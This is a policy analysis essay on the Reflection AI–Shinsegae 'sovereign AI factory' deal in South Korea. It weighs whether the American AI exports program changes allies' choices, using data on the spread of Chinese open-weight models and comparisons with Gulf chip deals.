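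The partners call their project a Korean sovereign AI factory, but the Korean government's own model program defines independence more narrowly. Under that definition, no model Reflection has trained would count as indigenous, however much Shinsegae adapted it. The government has not applied the definition to data centers, so the partners aren't breaking any rule by using "sovereign" more loosely.

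Seoul is buying American chips in large numbers despite strict rules about models. In October 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised President Lee 260,000 processors by 2030 for Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor Group and Naver. Shinsegae was not among the named recipients. A year later, the government announced another project, a flagship of its push for AI independence, to build a model that could compete with the leading Chinese open models. The government will contribute 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion), which participating companies must match, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Of the public money, 3.9 trillion won, or 83 percent, is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors.

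Private companies are doing the same on a larger scale. In October, Naver completed a contract under which the Canadian investment firm Brookfield will invest up to $9 billion in processors and data centers. The contract also met the last condition for a $1 billion investment by Nvidia in Naver (변, 2026, *네이버, 브룩필드와 90억달러 AI 인프라 계약…AI 팩토리 본격 추진*). Shinsegae's reliance on foreign technology is therefore ordinary by Korean standards, but its plan to use an American model as well sets the project apart.

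Seoul has reason to accept this because it relies on the United States for its defense and needs American chips to meet its AI goals. Draudt-Véjares and Lee see it seeking leverage by being hard to replace, above all in memory chips. They describe a division of labor in which the government pursues autonomy while companies form ties with American firms. The Shinsegae deal is an example of such ties. They warn that if Washington pulls back from the region or keeps treating the alliance as a series of transactions, South Korea could be left without a reliable partner or trapped inside American systems.

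All this makes the companies' claim that the Korean government supports the project believable. Yet their announcement names no Korean official, ministry or program. The Korea Times presented Lutnick's presence at the signing as a sign of Washington's support, but no Korean minister made a comparable gesture. So far, the claim rests on the word of two companies that benefit from making it. A reserved grid connection, a public loan or a government contract for the cloud service would be much better evidence.

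### Computing power and influence over rules

Helberg's forecast was about countries in general, and the basic figure supports him. The United States and China command more than 90 percent of the world's computing power, according to Draudt-Véjares and Lee. But such figures depend on how computing power is assigned to countries. The Korean site would count as South Korean by location, South Korean or mixed by ownership, and American by the origin of its chips.

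Haggard and McKinney, two former US diplomats, find that other governments are not copying American and Chinese AI law, so computing power does not lead directly to influence over rules. A White House order of June 2026 relies on voluntary work with developers, and Beijing's rules suit a market and political system that others will not copy. Haggard and McKinney argue that the most consequential decisions on AI governance over the next year and a half will come from Seoul and Tokyo.

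Their explanation partly supports Helberg. South Korea makes the memory and Japan dominates the silicon wafers that AI chips need, and they think standards set at such bottlenecks have influence abroad. But they give no example of a foreign developer that followed a Korean rule because it needed Korean memory. They argue more convincingly that the leading developers all have users in South Korea and so have to deal with its law. That influence comes from having customers, so a country can have it without building a data center.

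The European Union is a counterexample to Helberg. The EU and all other countries outside the United States and China together have less than a tenth of the world's computing power, yet the EU adopted the first comprehensive AI law in 2024. South Korea passed its own within a year. The EU had at least shown that a government could write such a law without leading in AI, though the timing doesn't prove that South Korea imitated it. American developers that want European customers have to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which the July 2026 revision of the law kept.

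The same revision postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the standards and tools for checking compliance weren't ready. Helberg could fairly take this as a sign that writing rules is easier than making them work. But the EU lacked agreed tests and people to carry them out, and more data centers would not have supplied either.

California is home to much of the American AI industry, and its law on the most advanced models has been in force since January 2026. Haggard and McKinney note that South Korea's decrees match it on some important points. A place that builds AI does seem to be shaping the rules elsewhere, but through the kind of state regulation that the Trump administration has tried to limit.

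Computing power would help AI governance in South Korea most if it were used to test models. Nearly all methods for evaluating AI are in English, and the country's new AI Safety Institute will need to run large models in Korean many times to find out how they behave. A small, guaranteed share of the 250-megawatt site would meet much of that need, but the companies' announcement doesn't reserve any.

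## Whether such deals keep allies from Chinese AI

The US government also hopes that projects like the Korean data center will shrink the market for Chinese AI. The Commerce Department writes in the Federal Register that one purpose of the export program is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Two days after the signing, *Nvidia-Backed Startup Plans Billion-Dollar AI Fortress in South Korea* (Curry, 2026) described the Korean site as a bulwark against Chinese open-source AI in the region.

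Supporters of the program argue that allies need AI and will buy it from somebody. The first supplier becomes hard to replace, they say, because engineers learn its tools and companies build products that depend on them. Chinese developers are attracting users with cheap models that anyone can download, so American companies need good downloadable models of their own. Supporters also say time is short. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, wanted Washington to win foreign markets "while China is still ramping up production".

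Demand for generative AI is growing in South Korea, where the rate of use reached 37.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up 6.4 percentage points in three months, according to Microsoft figures in The Asia Business Daily's *Wave of Global Entrants... 82% Reliance on Foreign AI*.

The claim that the first supplier is hard to replace applies much better to chips than to models. Moving a data center off Nvidia's processors means buying new machines and reworking the software. Replacing an open-weight model can take only a download and some testing, although a company that trained the old model on its own data must repeat that training. American developers had the early lead in South Korea. *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026) reports that 79.5 percent of the new models Korean developers published in 2023 were adaptations of American ones. In the first eight months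 of 2026, the American share was 35.9 percent, while the Chinese share had risen from 1.2 percent to 49.3 percent. Korean developers presumably did most of this work on Nvidia processors, so American hardware did little to keep Chinese models out.

### Chinese models worldwide

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. The Chinese total had passed the American one only the previous summer. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, more than all the American models combined.

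Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a large model to its own servers may add one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Lambert and Brand acknowledge the problem but find the same trend in the other data they checked. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41 percent, which is lower than Lambert and Brand's totals imply, probably because the company counts many models that they leave out.

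OpenRouter, a service that sends programmers' requests to many companies' models, comes closer to measuring use because it counts the tokens that models process. In the week of February 9 to 15, 2026, its customers used 4.12 trillion tokens from Chinese models and 2.94 trillion from American ones, the first time Chinese models had led, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US*. But OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, said that Chinese models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms", Dataconomy reported. Because many of these tokens come from American companies that use cheap models to run software agents on long tasks, the totals are weak evidence of what allied countries are choosing.

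Anthropic and OpenAI, however, still dominate AI purchases by American businesses, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). The payments company Ramp found that 6.1 percent of its customers that buy AI paid for platforms offering open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January.

The most careful evidence on actual use comes from science. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million research articles for language models that the researchers had used, not just mentioned. Among 2026 papers that relied on a single family of models, 37.1 percent of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model, after statistical adjustment. The figure was 9.2 percent among papers with no visible link to China, whose researchers used other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones. Scientists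 are not typical customers, and the comparison doesn't separate out South Korea. Still, the gap suggests that download counts greatly exaggerate how far Chinese models have spread outside China.

### Chinese models in South Korea

The Korean figures come from a study by Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. Choi examined 1,845 adapted models that Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August. Qwen was the base for 864 of them, five times as many as LG's Exaone, the most popular Korean model.

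This method counts only published models, so a hobbyist who uploads ten versions of Qwen counts ten times, while a bank that adapts a model for internal use is not counted. Choi therefore also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies, none of which reported using a Chinese AI service, according to 김 (2026) in *중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, a ZDNet Korea article. In *韩智库报告：今年1至8月，韩国近半新AI模型基于中国基模*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, 李 and 唐 (2026) reported that a check of GitHub code from 57 individual Korean developers found Chinese models in 14 cases. They quoted a researcher in Shenzhen who saw no contradiction between the two results, because developers choose tools for their own work while companies report what they have formally bought and deployed.

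The survey may also miss some use of Chinese AI. A company that runs Qwen on its own server, or buys Korean software with Qwen inside it, could truthfully say it uses no Chinese service. One official told Moon that for services with heavy traffic, "We mainly use Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek". Ordinary consumers mostly use ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to S&P Global (2026). Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, also said in July that the public uses American AI services while industry uses Chinese open-weight models.

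Price explains much of this. Lee (2026) reported in *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* that, according to the Rockbridge study, output tokens from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as those from comparable leading models, but running a full set of benchmark tests on them costs about a quarter as much. If output were the only cost, the Chinese models would have needed more than eight times as many tokens to finish the same tests. An American model that uses fewer tokens, as Reflection says Beam does, could compete on total cost even with a higher price per token.

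Rockbridge's data end in August, two months before Reflection released Beam, so they don't cover Beam's use in Korea. There is some evidence that good American open models can attract users. Lambert and Brand found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the downloads typical for large models of their size, while some well-known Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, had far fewer than is typical. But GPT-OSS and Nemotron gained users by being available on the internet. If the aim is to offer Koreans an alternative to Qwen, publishing a better model would probably do more than building a data center.

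Chinese companies' own license terms are also putting off some Korean customers. In November, Baidu released a model called Ernie 5.5 Flash Base under a license that excludes South Korea, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The ban extends to models derived from it and to anything those models produce. The same month, MiniMax excluded South Korea from the license for an image model, citing national AI rules, copyright and content safety. But Tencent, which had excluded the country from a preview model in April, released the finished version in July with no regional limits, and Baidu released a later Ernie model under an equally open license within weeks of the restricted one. Kim Hyun-ju of the Korea AI Software Industry Association said the bigger problem is that nobody can predict the terms.

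Koreans have begun to apply Washington's argument about first suppliers to China. In October, 김 described industry worries about depending on Qwen and similar models, and about the cost of switching if their licenses change. Lee adds that Alibaba sells cloud services as well as publishing models, which could make its customers harder to win back. If dependence on a model grows over time, Reflection is entering the Korean market late.

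### Chinese chips and data centers

Chinese companies have less to offer in hardware. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed to packaged AI systems that Huawei and Alibaba sell abroad. These have had some success in the Gulf, where G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, used Huawei equipment until US government concerns led it to stop. But Chinese developers have been renting American processors in foreign data centers, the practice that the Commerce Department restricted in November. This suggests that Chinese factories can't make enough good chips for them, so China probably has few to spare for a 250-megawatt site abroad.

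South Korea would be an especially unlikely place to build a Chinese AI data center, because it depends on the United States for its defense and its largest companies sell memory to Nvidia. The published accounts of the Shinsegae deal name no Chinese bidder, so Chinese competition at this site is mainly about models. Because the models are free to download, American companies would earn most of their money from the rest of the project, which China was not threatening to take.

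### What South Korea would have done without the deal

To judge how much the deal changed, one has to know what would have happened without it. A government that pays people to insulate their homes faces the same problem, since some of them would have done it anyway.

Five months before the San Francisco signing, the American chipmaker Nvidia had already promised South Korean buyers about 260,000 processors, roughly two and a half times as many as the full Shinsegae site might hold. South Korea also ranked third in the world for notable AI models released in 2025, though far behind the United States with 50 and China with 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*. Without Reflection, Korean companies would very likely have kept installing Nvidia processors and running a mix of Korean, American and Chinese models on them.

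Shinsegae's own alternatives are less certain. It might have stayed out of the data center business or chosen another American partner, since it was negotiating with OpenAI about retail AI until April. A Chinese partner was also possible. Shinsegae had formed an online-shopping joint venture with Alibaba's international arm, which South Korea's competition authority approved in 2025, but selling goods with Alibaba is very different from filling a Korean data center with Chinese processors.

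How much the deal adds to American exports depends on what Korean buyers would have bought without it. On the cost estimates above, American companies might receive $4.7 billion if the partners built the whole site. If there was a 90 percent chance that Korean buyers would have spent the same sum on American equipment anyway, the deal would add $470 million to expected American exports. If the chance was 50 percent, it would add about $2.4 billion. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have published a serious estimate.

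Even a large figure would measure the effect of the deal, to which the government could have contributed nothing. If Laskin persuaded Chung to build a data center he would not otherwise have built, the credit belongs to Laskin. Crediting the program or the State Department would require evidence that, without official help, the two companies would have made no deal, or a smaller or later one.

Evidence that American support made a difference could include a rival Chinese offer that Shinsegae dropped after American officials stepped in, a federal loan made after private banks had refused to lend on workable terms, or a chip order that had stalled until Commerce moved the license forward. For the program as a whole, Commerce could check whether the groups behind the 33 packages it designated sign more foreign contracts over the next few years than applicants it has not approved. This comparison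 would somewhat overstate the program's effect, because officials presumably picked the stronger applicants first, but it would be much better than counting announcements.

To counter Chinese AI, the data center would also have to change which models Koreans use. Reflection and Shinsegae plan to rent computing power to businesses across the country, and a Korean startup could rent their processors to run Qwen. The November chip rule restricts customers with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, but it doesn't stop a Korean customer from using a Chinese model. The joint venture could forbid Chinese models in its contracts, but it would then lose business from the developers who made nearly half of the country's newly published models. It seems more likely that the data center would run a fair amount of Chinese AI.

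### The case against the program, and the reply

In June 2026, Winter-Levy and Tawil argued that the administration should use the export program for economic statecraft, or trade and finance used for strategic ends, instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. They objected that officials could take credit for sales that companies were about to close, and that Commerce had not named target markets or defined "national interest", the main test for designation.

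They propose that Commerce publish its priority markets and its criteria for choosing among proposals. If officials named in advance the countries where Chinese suppliers had a real chance, outsiders could later check whether the program's deals were in those countries, and officials would find it harder to redefine success after a deal came in. The Korean project would have been easy to judge under this system, since South Korea would probably not have been on the list.

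Others share the concern. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes that American AI companies' global sales channels already seem to work well, so they might free-ride on government help while officials claim the deals as political wins. CNAS wanted Commerce to focus on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than America's strategic interests call for, and to spend public money on exports the market would not have delivered. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program*, an earlier report that Winter-Levy co-wrote, points out that the program's funds are modest and that the government cannot negotiate in every market.

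Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* describes two pressures on the program: "commercial gravity," which draws companies toward easy markets, and "political gravity," which draws officials toward deals that well-connected people want. South Korea is among the easiest foreign markets for an American chip company. On the political side, Curry, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Reflection's investors include a group backed by Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, and added that Shinsegae also has ties to him. Neither connection shows that officials favored the deal, but without published criteria, officials can't easily prove that they didn't.

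The administration's best reply is that its rules already account for additionality, since Mondaq's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* explains that they favor proposals that could sway an undecided buyer. Officials can also offer help that companies cannot provide themselves. The Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. IAPS reports that Kratsios supports selling complete packages because, he says, foreign governments often struggle with AI projects, particularly in poorer countries. And if Leicht is right about timing, bringing a sale forward from 2029 to 2026, before Chinese chips improve, may make it much more valuable.

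This is a reasonable defense of the program, but South Korea is a poor example to support it. Shinsegae is a large conglomerate in a rich country with experienced engineers and easy access to American chips. The defense would be stronger in sub-Saharan Africa, which the Washington Examiner's *America has a plan to win the AI export race* calls "still genuinely contestable". It also requires officials to apply their own preference for contested markets. They could show that they do by publishing their reasons for each designation, which would meet much of what Winter-Levy and Tawil want.

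The economic case for the program also depends on whether the sale would have happened without it. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* stresses American jobs as well as security, and a sale to South Korea supports jobs whether or not a Chinese company wanted the contract. But if the sale would have happened anyway, it would have supported the same jobs without the program.

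#### Too few people to sell it

At a congressional hearing in July, the officials responsible for selling American technology abroad themselves raised doubts about staffing. The Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the program's work overseas, has about 200 people and is present at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, the assistant secretary of commerce for global markets, said these offices still cover about 95 percent of the world economy. They don't cover many of the small and poor countries where government help might matter most.

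Fogel was pleased that the program had drawn 78 applications, about three times what his staff expected. Companies clearly want the benefits, but they would want them even if they didn't need them. The applications also mean more work for the same 200 people, who may be tempted to spend their time on deals that are already close to signing.

At the same hearing, Caleb Orr of the State Department said the department had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains for American companies since January 2025. The Commerce Department reported $428 billion in deals that its clients verified during 2025. A client can confirm that it received help and won a contract, but it has little reason to tell the government that it would have won without the help.

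### Qatar and the United Arab Emirates

Government involvement was stronger in two deals in the Gulf. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies operate in the country. QAI's allotment alone is about the size of the full Shinsegae site.

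The other deal dates from 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes an unusual agreement that the two companies negotiated with input from both governments. It requires G42 to follow security standards and American export law, and it provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London if the companies have a dispute.

| | Reflection AI and Shinsegae | Qatar | Microsoft and G42 |
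|---|---|---|---|
| Binding terms | Memorandum; no final contracts announced | Agreement between governments; no penalties in the announcement | Binding agreement between the companies, with penalties and arbitration |
| Chip licenses | None announced, and a Korean site may not need one | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Washington approved exports to a site that Microsoft runs |
| Financing | Shinsegae's responsibility; no lender named | Not in the announcement | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
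| Security conditions | None published beyond general export rules | Limits on physical and remote access, checks on customers, federal monitoring | Exclusion of Chinese entities and a joint compliance committee |

In both Gulf deals, Washington controlled something the buyer badly wanted. Qatar could not get the chips without American permission, so the US government's contribution is clear. It is less clear whether the deal will keep Qatar from using Chinese AI. The conditions should stop Chinese companies from secretly using the chips, but the announcement doesn't mention Chinese models.

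G42's agreement with Microsoft is the best example of a deal that did move a partner away from China. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. Chavez notes that these steps went beyond the agreement and that G42 took some of them in anticipation of it. The prospect of American chips and investment seems to have been enough to persuade the company. But G42 had Chinese ties to give up and good reason to fear that Washington would refuse to supply it. South Korea can already buy the chips, and its data centers had no comparable dependence on China, so American officials had little leverage and few Chinese ties to ask it to cut.

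American officials also presented a third Gulf project, the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, as a strategic win over China. The companies announced it in May 2025 and planned to install about 100,000 Nvidia GB300 processors in the first phase. Five months later, Chavez wrote that Washington had not yet authorized the chip exports and that the two governments were still negotiating the security terms. The administration therefore celebrated this project early, as it did with the South Korean one.

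### Asian governments between the two powers

Reema Bhattacharya, the Verisk Maplecroft analyst, doubts that most Asian governments want to choose a side. In the AFP report that The Star published, she predicted that they would quietly cooperate with Washington "on their terms" and give Beijing some concessions to keep relations calm.

South Korea's conduct in 2026 fits part of this. Seoul has bought American processors and paid for Korean models, but it has not stopped Korean industry from using Chinese models. In October, an opposition lawmaker pointed out that the government's own AI platform for civil servants included a model from a research institute in Beijing. Bae, the science minister, acknowledged this and said that models from the national development project would replace it. His decision moves the government away from a Chinese supplier, but in favor of Korean models rather than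 American ones.

Singapore comes closer to Bhattacharya's description. Its national AI program built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Qwen in late 2025, weeks before the government signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The Philippines has aligned itself more closely with the United States by agreeing to explore an industrial park under the same partnership. Qatar accepted American security conditions in return for chips. Governments seem more willing to commit to the United States on hardware, where it has the better product and can refuse to sell it, than on models, which they can mix freely.

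Many governments say they want to depend on neither the United States nor China. CNAS (2026) reported that in February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined AI sovereignty as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. Few of these countries could achieve that, and signing a declaration takes little effort. But the same month, Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, found that many countries were working to reduce their dependence on the United States in particular.

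The US government then gave allies another reason to look beyond American AI. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the company concluded it had to shut them down for everyone, and that the public did not regain access to Fable 5 until June 30. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argued that the administration had "set fire to its own strategy" of exporting American AI.

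For a Korean company, the cutoff and Baidu's license terms both show the risk of relying on a single foreign supplier. The sensible response is to keep several models ready and hold copies of their weights. Beam could be one of those models, and Qwen would probably be another.
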